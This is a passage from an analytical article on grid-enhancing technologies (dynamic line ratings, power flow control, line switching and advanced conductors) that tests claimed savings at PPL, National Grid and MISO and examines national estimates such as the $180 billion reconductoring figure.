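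There is good evidence that the sensors helped. A 17 percent gain in a line's limit can remove nearly all its congestion, because the congestion cost falls to zero once the limit is above the flow that the cheapest plants would produce. PJM (2024), which does not sell the technology, confirmed that the dynamic ratings on the Juniata–Cumberland line were higher than the ambient-adjusted ones during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Without them, PJM would have had to change which plants were running at a time when that would have been very difficult. PPL's engineers also said on T&D World's 2025 podcast *Dynamic Line Ratings* that real-time performance was better than in their simulations.

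A typical year's saving is probably closer to PPL's forecast of $23.5 million than to $77 million. Even the $6 million in PJM's model would repay the $1 million cost in about two months, so PPL made a good investment. But applying the savings from its best winter to other lines would greatly overstate the total.

The savings from avoided construction also depend on the alternative. FERC puts the cost of rewiring the Susquehanna–Harwood lines at $12 million and the cost of sensors there at less than $500,000. The $50 million figure is for a rebuild, which would have added several times as much capacity as the sensors did.

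PJM had approved new wires for the Juniata–Cumberland line in February 2022, and PPL applied for state permission two weeks after the dynamic ratings went live. The state approved the work on March 16, 2023, according to a letter from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) asking PPL for the project's status and cost. This was too late to explain the fall in congestion that winter, but it means that on the line with the largest reported savings, the sensors served as a bridge to a conventional upgrade rather than a replacement for it.

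### Who received the savings

In the earlier example, a full line held plant A to 400 megawatts, and customers paid $100 per megawatt-hour for its power while the plant received $50. The grid operator collects the difference, which is $20,000 an hour. Market monitors report this sum as congestion, and PPL's figures are probably of the same kind. The sum is much larger than the $5,000 an hour of extra production cost, and customers are supposed to get it back as credits.

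Between June and December 2021, PJM customers received credits for 44.8 percent of the congestion charges they had paid, according to PR Newswire's *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive*, a release from PJM's market monitor. At that rate, avoiding $64 million of congestion would have saved customers about $35 million, after subtracting the credits they would have lost.

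When the state asked who would gain from new wires on the Juniata–Cumberland line, PPL Electric Utilities' *Response to Data Request of the Bureau of Technical Utility Services* (2022) attributed most of the benefit to customers of other utilities. Pennsylvania's share was 62 percent, with 27 percent for Metropolitan Edison, 19 percent for PECO and 16 percent for PPL. The other 38 percent fell outside the state, including 13 percent for Baltimore Gas and Electric.

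The sensors relieved the same line, so their benefits probably spread in much the same way. PPL's 16 percent share of $35 million is less than $6 million, or about $4 per customer in an exceptional winter. This rough estimate leaves out the other two lines and the savings from running cheaper plants.

### National Grid and Elia

The Columbia authors also cite projects in Britain and Belgium, but the three results measure different things.

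| Utility | Extent | Reported result | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 31 miles (50 km) | About 17 percent more capacity | Ambient-adjusted rating | PPL |
| National Grid, Britain | 275 km | £20 million a year | Projection | National Grid |
| Elia, Belgium | 33 lines | About 30 percent more capacity, over 90 percent of the time | Static rating | Supplier |

National Grid announced its deployment in June 2025 and said the system could serve about 75,000 more homes. Its projected saving is about £73,000 a year per kilometer. PPL's saving of $64 million on 23 kilometers is nearly $3 million per kilometer, another sign that the line and that winter were unusual.

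Elia, Belgium's grid operator, has far more experience with dynamic ratings than PPL and uses them on lines from 70 to 380 kilovolts. The 30 percent figure comes from Ampacimon, which supplied both Elia and PPL. It is a comparison with a static rating, so ambient-adjusted ratings alone would have captured some of the gain. The figure also doesn't measure financial benefit. Elia told a FERC workshop in 2021 that its lines with dynamic ratings were more reliable than its others, which is more credible coming from a customer than from the seller.

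### Where the gains run out

The gain is smallest in hot, still weather, when air conditioners often push demand to its peak. FERC reports that in a trial on a National Grid line in Massachusetts, dynamic ratings averaged about 16 percent above ambient-adjusted ones. That average excludes the hours when dynamic ratings were lower, which made up 22 percent of the time in summer and 27 percent in winter. Ampacimon's *DLR in Planning FERC 1920 and beyond* (2024) compares two lines. One, in a cold, windy place, could carry over 125 percent of its static rating 99 percent of the time. The other, in a warm desert, had a dynamic rating below its static one 10 percent of the time.

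Supporters reply that a low rating in still air is correct and that the higher rating was unsafe. Lines also become congested in other weather. Cold strained PJM during Winter Storm Elliott, and wind farms produce the most power when the wind is also cooling the lines. Ampacimon says a ski resort in the French Alps, where demand peaks in winter, needed no new line after four years of dynamic ratings.

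Data centers are a harder case because they run day and night all year. A line that serves one must carry its power even on a hot, still July afternoon, when the line's rating is low. For this reason PJM supports dynamic ratings as an operating tool but warns against treating them as a substitute for long-term planning. Ampacimon partly agrees. It considers firm connections possible only where the added load coincides with the gains in line capacity. Dynamic ratings can therefore lower electricity prices in many hours of the year but do little to help a utility promise a data center full service. They would fit better with non-firm service, under which the data center would cut its use in the few hours when the rating is low.

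Equipment other than the wire can also limit how much power a line carries. During Winter Storm Elliott, the Juniata–Cumberland line had spare capacity, but a transformer at the Juniata substation was a constraint. The price of its congestion reached PJM's maximum in 73 pricing intervals over two days, and PJM (2023) lists it among the largest constraints. Some lines have voltage or stability limits, which do not change with the weather. Utilities can avoid much of this problem by choosing lines where the wire sets the limit, or by replacing any equipment with a lower limit. For one line in Ohio, the utility AES estimated that dynamic ratings plus new wire on selected stretches would cost $390,000 and take a year, compared with $1.63 million and two years for rewiring the whole line.

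Congestion can also move to the next line on the route. Suppose a new rating in the example raises the first line's limit from 400 to 500 megawatts, but the next line can carry only 450. Plant B still has to supply the last 50 megawatts, so the price stays at $100 and customers pay as much as before, apart from any change in credits. Production costs fall by $2,500 an hour instead of $5,000. A utility that measured only the first line would correctly report that it had eliminated congestion there. PPL's figures cover only its three lines, so they would not show such a shift.

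Raising a line's limit cannot increase the lowest possible cost of production, because PJM could still run the same plants as before. PJM can then apply dynamic ratings to the next congested line, if that line is suitable. But many lines would need them. Gridraven, which sells software for dynamic ratings, told Energy Central that 42 of PJM's most congested lines had about $75 million in congestion costs between late March and early May 2026. PJM's total for the period was over $560 million, so eliminating congestion on all 42 lines would have removed about 13 percent of it, even if none had moved elsewhere.

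## Power flow control in Britain and line switching in the US Midwest

Sensors like PPL's raise the limit of a line that is full. A utility can instead move some of the power to another line. The Columbia paper's example is National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales and has installed power flow devices at three substations. In their March white paper, Arent and colleagues also describe switching selected lines off, which needs no new equipment on the grid. The grid operator in the US Midwest now considers requests to do this.

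### Why one line fills up before its neighbor

Where two lines connect the same two places, power divides between them according to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current. On high-voltage lines this is mostly reactance, an effect of the magnetic field around the wires that grows with the length of the line. How much room each line has left makes no difference. For two parallel paths with reactances X₁ and X₂:

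First path's share of the power = X₂ / (X₁ + X₂)

Suppose 300 megawatts must travel from north to south over two paths with reactances of 0.1 and 0.2, in relative units. The first path can carry 150 megawatts and the second 300. The first path's share of the power is 0.2 / 0.3, or two-thirds, so it would carry 200 megawatts and the second path 100. To keep the first path within its limit, the operator has to hold the total to 225 megawatts. The second path then carries 75 megawatts, a quarter of its capacity.

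Adding 0.1 to the first path's reactance makes it equal to the second's. Each path then carries 150 megawatts, and the full 300 gets through. Subtracting 0.1 from the second path's reactance would have the same effect.

Engineers call a share like this two-thirds a power transfer distribution factor. A real network has thousands of lines, and engineers need a factor for each combination of a line and a pair of places that trade power. Arent and colleagues list these factors among the data that many US utilities withhold from technology vendors, so vendors can't easily show where a device would help.

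### Devices that change the split

A modular series controller is a set of power electronics that a utility connects in line with a circuit, usually at a substation. It adds a small voltage a quarter of a cycle out of step with the current, which changes the flow as raising or lowering the circuit's reactance would. Utilities install more units when they need a larger effect.

The phase-shifting transformer, which British engineers call a quadrature booster, is an older and bulkier machine. Power flows between two places because the voltage wave at the sending end runs slightly ahead of the one at the receiving end. The transformer changes that lead on one line. In the example, a shift of about 9 degrees on the first path would even out the flows, if the reactances are on the common base of 100 megawatts. These transformers also help prevent loop flows, in which power takes an inefficient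 or congested route through the grid.

Arent and colleagues describe advanced power flow control as "smart switches". This is misleading because neither device has to open a circuit to work, and every line stays in service.

### Three substations in northern England

Scotland has more wind power than it can use, and most of the demand is in the south of England. When the lines between them are full, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, turns wind farms down and has plants farther south, often gas-fired, generate more. Such measures cost about £1.4 billion in 2024, according to NESO's *Boundary Flow Smoothing Feasibility Report* (2026).

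After a trial project in 2019, National Grid installed SmartValves, series controllers made by Smart Wires, at the Harker, Penwortham and Saltholme substations. According to National Grid's *Power flow project extension to unlock further 500 MW of capacity*, the first installation used 48 SmartValves on five circuits and added 1.5 gigawatts of capacity. National Grid expanded two of the sites in 2022/23, after a nearby power station closed, and gained another 500 megawatts.

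The manufacturer's case study, Smart Wires' *National Grid*, lists phase-shifting transformers, new wires on existing lines, and replacement transformers as the alternatives that the planners considered. A utility can add SmartValves or move them to another site, which would be useful in the United States, where utilities have to plan for data centers that may never open. If a data center doesn't open, a new line built for it is of little use, but the utility could move SmartValves to another full line.

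Unlike a dynamic rating, a series controller doesn't depend on the weather, so it is better suited to a data center that needs full service all year. But it requires a parallel line with spare capacity at the same moment, so it has nowhere to send the power if every line into an area is full.

The 2 gigawatt figure may overstate how much more power can reach the south. British planners divide the grid with imaginary lines called boundaries and calculate how much power can safely cross each one. Smart Wires describes the gain as capacity "across multiple boundaries". The three involved are B6 at the Scottish border, then B7 and B7a in northern England, and power from Scotland has to cross all of them to reach the south. If the 2 gigawatts is the sum of gains of about 670 megawatts at each boundary, only about 670 megawatts more can get there.

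Frazer-Nash Consultancy found the same problem when it studied a different method for NESO, using batteries and other flexible equipment to smooth out short peaks in the flow. With data from January 2024 to March 2025, the consultants found that smoothing would let operators run individual boundaries closer to their limits. But limits elsewhere often blocked the additional power, and the savings came to only £0.7 million to £4 million a year before the cost of the service.

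Millican and colleagues write that 2 gigawatts is equivalent to roughly two million homes. National Grid said its first 1.5 gigawatts was equivalent to one million homes, and at that ratio 2 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 1.3 million.

### What the £390 million measures

Millican and colleagues present the £390 million as money that customers have saved over seven years, but National Grid gives it as an estimate of what they will save. Smart Wires (2024) published the same announcement in May 2024, less than seven years after the trial project, so the seven-year period could not have ended by then. It still had not ended when the Columbia paper came out.

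The estimate is National Grid's own. It combines lower payments for turning plants down and up with spending on new infrastructure that the company expects to avoid. National Grid does not say how much comes from each, what it would otherwise have built, or whether it has subtracted the cost of the devices. National Grid's *RIIO-T3 Innovation Annex* (2024), part of its spending plan for 2026 to 2031, repeats the claim with the amount blacked out. It also says that the benefits reported for a selection of innovation projects come from cost-benefit analysis, and that tracking such benefits is often difficult.

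£390 million spread evenly is about £56 million a year. That is 4 percent of what NESO spent on full lines in 2024, or about £2 per British household if households received all of it.

A newer figure is more useful because it covers savings National Grid says it has delivered. The company's *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26* reports £221 million over three years from line ratings and power flow devices together. National Grid's separate figures for line ratings differ too much to show how much came from each. It has credited line ratings with £21 million over five years, while the 2024 annex gives over £150 million in three years for a group of services consisting mostly of higher ratings. If the first figure is used, the power flow devices would account for nearly all of the £221 million; if the second is used, they would account for perhaps a third.

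National Grid's plan for 2026 to 2031, *Turning Ambition into Action*, includes five new power flow control installations on four major north-south routes. The company is also working with Smart Wires on software to coordinate its existing devices. Utilities have generally used series controllers to push power off full lines. Studies for the project, published by the Energy Networks Association, found that also pulling power onto emptier lines at the same time was much more effective. The preliminary estimate of the benefit to consumers is £19.8 million. The studies used a simplified model of the network and left out how operators would adjust their phase-shifting transformers after a fault, so the best locations for new devices may change.

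### Switching a line off to carry more power

Topology optimization changes the layout of the grid by opening or closing circuit breakers. Taking a line out of service can increase the amount of power that gets through. In the example with two paths, disconnecting the first sends all the power over the second, which can carry 300 megawatts.

| Arrangement | First path | Second path | Total | Capacity left if the second path fails |
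|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths in service | 150 MW | 75 MW | 225 MW | 150 MW |
| 0.1 of reactance added to the first path | 150 MW | 150 MW | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| First path switched off | 0 | 300 MW | 300 MW | None until the operator reconnects the first path |

Switching achieves the same 300 megawatts as the series controller, and operators don't have to buy anything. The drawback, shown in the last column, is reliability. Grid operators keep the system able to survive the sudden loss of any one line or power plant, so they could not accept the third arrangement on a grid with only two paths. A real grid has many other routes, so some lines can be out of service without breaking that rule.

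Breaker arrangements that relieve a full line are hard to find. Each breaker can be open or closed, so 20 breakers allow 2²⁰ arrangements, or just over a million, and a regional grid has thousands of breakers. Engineers have long switched lines by hand, relying on experience. Optimization software searches for useful arrangements and then tests whether the grid would still withstand a failure.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) treats switching as a complement to changing which plants run, the usual remedy for a full line. EPRI adds in its 2024 fact sheet, *Transmission Topology Optimization*, that switching is not meant to replace new lines.

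### Requests to MISO

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in 15 states, from Minnesota to Louisiana, and in the Canadian province of Manitoba. According to Arent and colleagues, it recently began to let companies that trade in its market use the software themselves. A company looks for a helpful change in the layout and submits it to MISO, which evaluates it and decides whether to approve it.

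This leaves the search to companies with a reason to do it. A wind farm owner loses sales when the line carrying its power is congested, and a utility on the other side pays more for power. But these companies will look for changes that benefit themselves. Relieving a congested line tends to lower prices on the expensive side and can raise them on the cheap side, so part of the requester's gain may come at other customers' expense.

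Arent and colleagues give only one savings figure for MISO, a reduction of more than $57 million in congestion-related costs from a single reconfiguration. The figure comes from a developer of topology optimization tools, which has an obvious interest in reporting large savings and is likely to publicize its best case, so it is weak evidence of what a typical request would save. It is also unclear what the developer counted as "congestion-related" costs. If the $57 million refers to congestion charges, customers saved less than that overall, because they would have received part of the money back as credits.

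Even at face value, $57 million is little more than a dollar for each of the roughly 45 million people MISO serves. That is still a good return on opening a few breakers, and dozens of such cases would matter, but the developer's figure cannot show whether dozens exist.

The support of MISO's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, carries more weight because the firm doesn't sell the software. Arent and colleagues cite its *2024 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2025), which recommends that MISO use topology optimization more broadly. The software would automatically look for ways around congested lines, so MISO would no longer rely only on proposals that utilities work out by hand.

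Requests of this kind are harder to justify where there is no organized wholesale market, as in much of the Southeast and West, because customers there have little way of knowing what congestion on a line costs. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, notes in *Transmission Congestion for 2024* (2025) that congestion costs are generally visible only in regions with such markets, and it estimates the national total by scaling up from those regions.

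### Where the savings appear on the bill

In the United States, relieving congestion lowers the energy part of the bill. If a device or a new layout also lets a utility avoid building a line, customers save on the transmission part over the decades in which they would have paid for the line. Neither relieving congestion nor avoiding a line does much to lower the region-wide capacity prices through which data centers have raised costs in PJM.

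Britain has a single national wholesale price, so a full transmission line does not create the price differences that US market monitors count as congestion. Instead, the operator pays plants to change their output and recovers the money through a balancing charge on electricity suppliers, who pass it on to customers. National Grid's savings on these payments therefore cannot be compared directly with the congestion figures from PPL or MISO.

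### Why operators hesitate

Arent and colleagues consider grid operators' concerns about reliability legitimate. A blackout can severely harm the public and end the careers of those responsible, while few people notice when an operator passes up a saving. Transmission owners have little reason to press for change either, since they do not bear most of the cost of congestion.

When an operator switches off a line, engineers may have to recheck the settings of protective relays, which detect faults and trip the breakers, because those settings suit the grid's usual layout. Frequent switching also wears out breakers. A line that the grid can spare at noon may be essential by early evening, and the operator has to reconnect a switched-off line quickly if another one fails.

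Power flow devices carry a milder version of the same risk, because a setting that relieves one line can overload another. National Grid's coordination project includes studies to check for this. Such checks take time, and Arent and colleagues point out that utility engineers are already stretched by daily operations and long queues of connection requests. The automatic searches that MISO's monitor recommends would find promising layouts for them, but someone would still have to check that each one could withstand a failure.

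## Replacing conductors, and the $180 billion estimate

When every line into an area is full, power flow devices and line switching cannot help, but a utility can replace the wires on the existing towers, which engineers call reconductoring. The Columbia paper's largest savings figure comes from a study of advanced conductors, the newest type of wire.

### How a composite core doubles the current

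Most high-voltage lines in the United States use a century-old design in which strands of aluminum surround a steel core. The aluminum carries most of the current and the steel provides much of the strength. Advanced conductors replace the steel with carbon fiber or another composite. This core is stronger than steel for its size, so it can be thinner, which leaves room for more aluminum in a wire of the same diameter.

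*Reconductoring with Advanced Conductors Can Accelerate the Rapid Transmission Expansion*, an April 2024 technical report by Chojkiewicz, Paliwal and colleagues, compares steel-core and composite-core wires. A common steel-core wire, 28 millimeters thick, can run continuously at about 75°C. Above that, it gradually loses strength. A composite-core wire of the same size has 23 percent less resistance. It can run at 180°C because it relies on its core for strength.

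The heat balance behind dynamic line ratings shows how much each difference matters. These limits are for a 40°C day with strong sun and a light breeze:

| Wire | Temperature | Net cooling (watts per meter) | Resistance (ohms per meter) | Current limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel core | 75°C | 46 | 0.000086 | 730 amps |
| Composite core | 75°C | 46 | 0.000066 | 830 amps |
| Composite core | 180°C | 299 | 0.000089 | 1,830 amps |

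The extra aluminum adds only 14 percent. Nearly all the rest comes from running the wire hotter, because a hotter wire sheds far more heat. Some utilities already let steel-core wire reach 100°C and get 1,030 amps, as in the earlier example. They would gain about 80 percent by replacing it. The usual claim of "about twice" is a fair middle figure.

The new wire loses less power than the old one at the same current. At full load, though, it carries two and a half times the current and loses more than six times as much power as heat.

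Steel-core wire can run hot too. Since the 1970s, manufacturers have sold a version that tolerates 250°C, and 95 percent of the 44 utilities in Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Conductor Use Case Studies* (2023) have used it or plan to. Its weakness is sag. Suppose a wire hangs 8 meters below its supports in the middle of a 300-meter span. Heating it from 75°C to 180°C lengthens a steel core by about 36 centimeters, which is enough to make the wire hang more than 2 meters lower. A carbon-fiber core lengthens by about 5 centimeters, and the wire drops by only about 35. (Both figures ignore the small effect of lower tension.)

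Two meters of extra sag can bring a wire too close to a road or a tree. The utility then has to raise the towers or run the wire below its full rating, and either choice gives up much of the benefit of reconductoring. The main advantage of a composite core is that the utility can run the wire at the higher temperature without rebuilding the line.

### Why the gain is simplest on short lines

Heat usually sets the limit on a short line. On a long one, the voltage drops too far, or the two ends risk falling out of step, before the wire gets too hot. Ignoring resistance, the power that a line carries is:

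Power = (sending voltage × receiving voltage / reactance) × sin(angle)

A phase-shifting transformer adjusts this phase angle, which operators have to keep well below 90 degrees. A longer line has more reactance, which lowers the maximum power it can carry. A new wire of the same diameter has almost the same reactance as the old one, even if it can withstand more heat.

The journal version of the study, *Accelerating transmission capacity expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way* (Chojkiewicz, Paliwal and colleagues, 2024), finds that new wire alone can double the capacity of US lines up to about 30 miles long. For lines of 30 to 50 miles, the utility may also need equipment to support the voltage. For longer lines, it would have to add a substation, with its own source of power, at least every 50 miles.

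The researchers found that 98 percent of US lines, by number rather than total length, are shorter than 50 miles. The other 2 percent include lines that bring cheap power from far away. As with dynamic ratings, the equipment at each end of a line also has to handle the extra current.

### What it costs and how long it takes

Advanced conductors cost two to four times as much per mile as conventional wire. But Chojkiewicz and colleagues estimate that the whole project of replacing an existing line's wire costs less than half as much per mile as building a new line, because the utility needs no new land or towers. They based this estimate on standard planning costs, and it agrees with the cost of actual projects in Belgium, the Netherlands and parts of the United States.

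The estimate assumes that the old towers need no changes, which is not always true. Avangrid's Connecticut utility considered putting new wire on a line with towers from 1924. According to Idaho National Laboratory, an inspection found that many of the towers and foundations needed significant work, so the company chose to rebuild the line. Rising wire prices may also have narrowed the cost advantage of reconductoring, because wire makes up a larger share of its cost than of the cost of a new line.

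Millican and colleagues write that utilities can install advanced conductors in months. Their source, *Supporting Advanced Conductor Deployment* (O'Boyle, Baker and Solomon, 2024), gives 18 to 36 months. Construction alone can be much quicker. In 2005, Xcel Energy doubled the current rating of a line into Minneapolis and St. Paul with eight weeks of construction, after giving one agency 30 days' notice. Still, two or three years is a more realistic basis for planning, and far less than the decade a new line takes.

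### Southern California Edison and AEP

Southern California Edison's Big Creek lines bring hydroelectric power from the Sierra Nevada toward Los Angeles. Parts of them sagged too low, so the utility put composite-core wire on 137 miles of circuit. CTC Global, which made the wire, reports 39 percent less sag and a rise in the current rating from 936 to 1,520 amps in *SCE Reconductors to Mitigate Sag and Improve Reliability*. It says the work took 18 months instead of 48 and cost $87 million less than the original estimate of $135 million.

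In their March white paper, Arent and colleagues put the capacity gain at over 40 percent, which is also the manufacturer's headline figure. The gain calculated from the two ratings is 62 percent. All of these numbers come from the company that sold the wire, but the utility's reason for choosing it is plausible, since it needed to fix the sag anyway and could keep its towers.

The utility had a similar reason on a smaller line near Palm Springs. EPRI's *Advanced Conductor Experience* explains that replacing or strengthening the towers would have required a new state certificate. With a light composite-core wire, the utility could leave the towers unchanged and do the work under a maintenance permit.

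American Electric Power (AEP) carried out the best-known US project in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas, where rolling blackouts in February 2011 had shown how little spare capacity the area had. AEP could not take the lines out of service, so its crews replaced one wire at a time, sending its current through a temporary bypass while the other wires stayed live. EPRI reports that they finished 240 miles of circuit in November 2015. According to the April 2024 technical report, the project came in millions of dollars under its budget of $225 million, or a little under $1 million a mile.

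That report says the project doubled the lines' capacity. But the two lines average about 120 miles, and heat is normally the limit only on much shorter lines. The doubling probably refers to how much current the wires can carry without overheating. How much more power the lines can deliver depends on the substations along the way and on voltage support.

An earlier AEP project near San Antonio shows why some utilities are wary. The new wire raised capacity by 75 percent and saved an estimated $600,000, even after accounting for its higher price. But the core broke three times during installation, once because of an operator's error and twice because of rough handling. Tests found nothing wrong with the wire, and the crews had no further breaks after more training.

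Other utilities have had worse experiences. A few in Idaho National Laboratory's survey no longer consider composite cores after problems on their own or nearby projects, and many have tried a given type only once or twice. AEP is probably the largest US user of CTC Global's wire, but has installed it on only 447 miles of circuit, about 1 percent of its network. In 2026, EPRI plans to test carbon-core wires further because utilities lack information on how to approve them. It also plans to study the risks that lines hotter than 150°C pose to workers and their tools.

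Utilities have nevertheless kept building. These are some of the projects since 2024:

- In Arkansas, the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency, finished rewiring a line from Dardanelle in July 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Conventional wire would have required it to replace steel towers.
- In Phoenix, the utility SRP raised a line's capacity by 80 percent in 18 months, with completion planned for summer 2024. The figures come from T&D World's *Reconductoring a transmission ROW in Phoenix*, a sponsored article.
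- In Iraq, the state transmission company switched on an 85-mile line in June 2026. CTC Global's *Iraq Energizes First 400 kV ACCC® Conductor Reconductoring Project* (2026) says its capacity more than doubled.

Belgium and the Netherlands plan to go further and rewire most of their 380-kilovolt networks by about 2035. Belgium's operator, Elia, expects its lines to carry at least twice as much current as before.

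### Where the $180 billion comes from

Millican and colleagues write that an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* projects savings of $180 billion by 2050 from "strategic deployment of GETs". Chojkiewicz and colleagues, who wrote that analysis, modeled only reconductoring. They treat GETs, including dynamic line ratings and power flow control, as a separate group. They call GETs extremely important, but say their potential is "typically limited and temporary" because it depends on conditions at the time.

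The error is less serious because the Columbia paper counts advanced conductors as GETs. But the sentence begins "All told" and follows examples of dynamic ratings and power flow control, so readers will naturally take the $180 billion as the value of all these measures together. In March, Arent and colleagues correctly attributed the figure to advanced conductors.

O'Boyle and colleagues also misreport the estimate, attributing the $180 billion to reconductoring along with "a robust build-out of new transmission". In the April 2024 technical report, reconductoring saves $180 billion if construction of new lines stays slow, while reconductoring and building new lines together save more than $400 billion.

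### How the model produces the saving

Chojkiewicz and colleagues first estimated the cost and capacity gain of replacing the conductors on each of 53,000 US lines. They then fed the results into ReEDS, a model from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory that divides the country into 134 zones joined by about 300 paths. For every two-year period, ReEDS calculates the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and transmission that meets demand. In the model, replacing conductors could at most double the capacity of each path, and any further increase required a new line.

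They ran four scenarios, with and without reconductoring, and with construction of new lines either held to its recent pace or unrestricted. The $180 billion is the difference that reconductoring makes when new construction stays slow. In that case, the country adds about 64 terawatt-miles of capacity between zones by 2035, compared with 16 without reconductoring, for 20 percent more spending on transmission, Utility Dive reported in 2024. (One terawatt-mile is a gigawatt of capacity over 1,000 miles.)

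All four scenarios assume the following:

- Wind and solar plants receive the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.
- Electricity demand grows quickly as cars, heating and industry switch to it.
- The last coal plants close by 2035.
- Nobody builds a new gas plant after 2023 unless it captures its carbon dioxide or was already under construction.

Under these assumptions, when transmission is scarce, the model cannot bring in enough wind and solar power from other zones, keep coal plants open or build ordinary gas plants. It instead builds more gas plants with carbon capture, which are expensive and not yet available at scale. With new wires, it can use cheaper wind and solar power. Chojkiewicz and colleagues say the saving comes largely from this change in the mix of plants.

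The $180 billion saving is 3 to 4 percent of the cost of generation and transmission. Spread evenly through 2050, it is about $6.4 billion a year, or 0.16 cents for each kilowatt-hour that Americans use today, which is just under 1 percent of the average household price. The model subtracts tax credits from the cost of power, so it leaves out costs that taxpayers would bear.

### What has changed since

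US policy no longer matches most of these assumptions. In July 2025, Congress ended the tax credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless those projects are running by the end of 2027. The same law ended the credit for buying electric cars. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed in June 2025 to repeal its carbon limits for power plants, and the Department of Energy has ordered several coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. Utilities are building ordinary gas plants, many to serve data centers.

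An example with invented prices shows how much this could matter. Suppose new wires let a zone import wind power at $30 per megawatt-hour. If the alternative is a gas plant with carbon capture at $90, each megawatt-hour saves $60. If the zone can build an ordinary gas plant at $50, the saving falls to $20. If the wind power also loses its tax credit and costs $45, the saving is $5.

The real effect would vary by place, and growing demand would increase the saving because it makes additional line capacity more valuable. The April 2024 technical report cited a forecast that data centers would need nearly 35 gigawatts by 2030, while Berkeley Lab's central estimate is now an average of 74 gigawatts. On balance, the saving under today's policies is probably well below $180 billion. The study cannot show how far below, because all four of its scenarios include the policy assumptions.

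Neither the engineering nor the cost advantage over new lines depends on any of this. Even with no restrictions on new lines, reconductoring made up 66 percent of the capacity the model added between zones by 2035, because it cost less.

Advanced conductors also suit data centers better than dynamic ratings, because their added capacity is available even on hot, still afternoons. In 2018, Black Hills Energy restrung a five-year-old line in Cheyenne, Wyoming, with composite-core wire because data centers in the area needed more power than the line could carry.

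## Two 2026 estimates of national savings

The savings at PPL, National Grid and MISO came from a small number of lines, and the $180 billion estimate covers only new conductors. Two 2026 studies estimated national savings from other measures. MIT researchers modeled the US power system in 2035 and found that GETs would save at most about $1.34 billion a year. The Brattle Group estimated that fuller use of the grid could save customers $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years.

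### How the MIT study works

For *The System Value of Grid-Enhancing Technologies under Alternative Transmission Deployment Strategies*, Knittel, Senga and Vuppanapalli (2026) used GenX, an open-source planning model. It is a least-cost model, as *Establishing best practices for modeling long duration energy storage* (2024) explains, and works much like the one behind the $180 billion estimate. In simplified form, it minimizes this sum:

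Annual system cost = yearly cost of investments + upkeep + fuel and other running costs

The flow on each line must stay within the line's limit. The MIT researchers modeled GETs by raising that limit by 5 to 30 percent on from none to all of the eligible lines. The saving is the annual system cost in a run without GETs minus the cost in a run with them.

The MIT News summary *MIT finds billions in potential grid savings* apparently refers to this study. It lists dynamic line ratings, power flow control and topology optimization as the technologies the researchers examined. It does not list advanced conductors, for which a range of 5 to 30 percent would be too low.

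Knittel and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which lines to equip:

- by economic value, meaning how much the system's total cost would fall if the line could carry one more megawatt
- by how often the line is congested
- at random, with better odds for congested lines
- at random, with equal odds for every line

Ranking power lines by the hours they are full can give a different answer from ranking them by the dollars that more capacity would save. Suppose one line is full for 2,000 hours a year, and power is $5 per megawatt-hour cheaper at one end than at the other during those hours. One more megawatt of capacity would save $10,000 a year. If a second line is full for only 400 hours but the price difference is $100, one more megawatt would save $40,000.

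In the model, these two methods selected substantially different lines when only a few received GETs, but they had similar effects on total cost. The largest saving under any strategy was about $1.34 billion a year. When GETs raised capacity by 30 percent on the 10 percent of lines chosen by congestion, the saving was about $25 million, less than 2 percent of the maximum. Carbon dioxide emissions in that case were nearly the same as with GETs on every eligible line, so GETs on a few lines can change which plants run without saving much money.

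MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research, which published the study, writes in its online description that targeting congested lines captures most of the value at lower cost. That may be true when utilities equip a larger share of lines, but it is not true when they equip 10 percent.

One likely reason for the small saving is that relieving congestion on one line can just move it to the next. If three consecutive lines on a route can carry 400, 420 and 440 megawatts, the route can carry 400. Adding 30 percent to the first line's capacity raises the route's limit to 420, because the second line becomes the constraint. Adding 30 percent to all three raises it to 520, so upgrading one line brings a sixth of the gain from upgrading all three. GenX can also add a power plant on the other side of a full line, which makes extra line capacity less valuable in the model than on a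 grid where the plants already exist.

### Costs and congestion outside the model

Knittel and colleagues do not state in their abstract whether their savings estimates are net of equipment costs, which could determine whether the smaller deployment is worthwhile. PPL paid about $1 million to equip three lines. At that price, ten years of savings would pay for about 750 lines at $25 million a year, or about 40,000 at $1.34 billion a year. If the estimates exclude equipment costs, the 10 percent case would break even within ten years only if the model has fewer than about 7,500 eligible lines, since 10 percent of 7,500 is 750. The reconductoring study covered 53,000 US lines, though many may not be eligible here.

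The abstract also gives no figure for data center demand in 2035. Higher demand usually makes line capacity more valuable, so if a model's demand forecast is too low or too high, its savings estimate probably will be too.

Planning models also simplify the grid. *Time to AC-t* (2026), which compares ways to represent transmission in GenX, uses 20 zones to represent networks with thousands of connection points. Only the capacity between zones limits the flow of power. A model like this cannot show congestion inside a zone, and PPL's 14-mile Juniata–Cumberland line would almost certainly lie within one. The simplest version also lets power take any path, as if the grid already had perfect power flow control. It would therefore show no benefit from redirecting power with devices like National Grid's SmartValves.

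To save computing time, GenX users often model a set of typical periods instead of the whole year. This can leave out the hours that matter most for congestion. The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (July 2026) found that most congestion costs occur in 5 percent of hours, or about 440 hours a year.

These simplifications would tend to make the estimate too low, but assuming a fixed percentage increase in capacity could make it too high. Dynamic ratings add little capacity on hot, still days, so a model that adds 30 percent in every hour would overstate capacity on those days.

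Howland (2026) reported in *What can best ease transmission bottlenecks?* that congestion added $12 billion to wholesale power costs in 2024. MIT's maximum savings estimate is about a ninth of that, though the comparison is loose because congestion totals usually exceed the production costs that GenX would count. In PJM alone, congestion exceeded $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to market monitor figures that Baker (2026) cites in *Advanced Transmission Technologies Stakeholder Meeting*.

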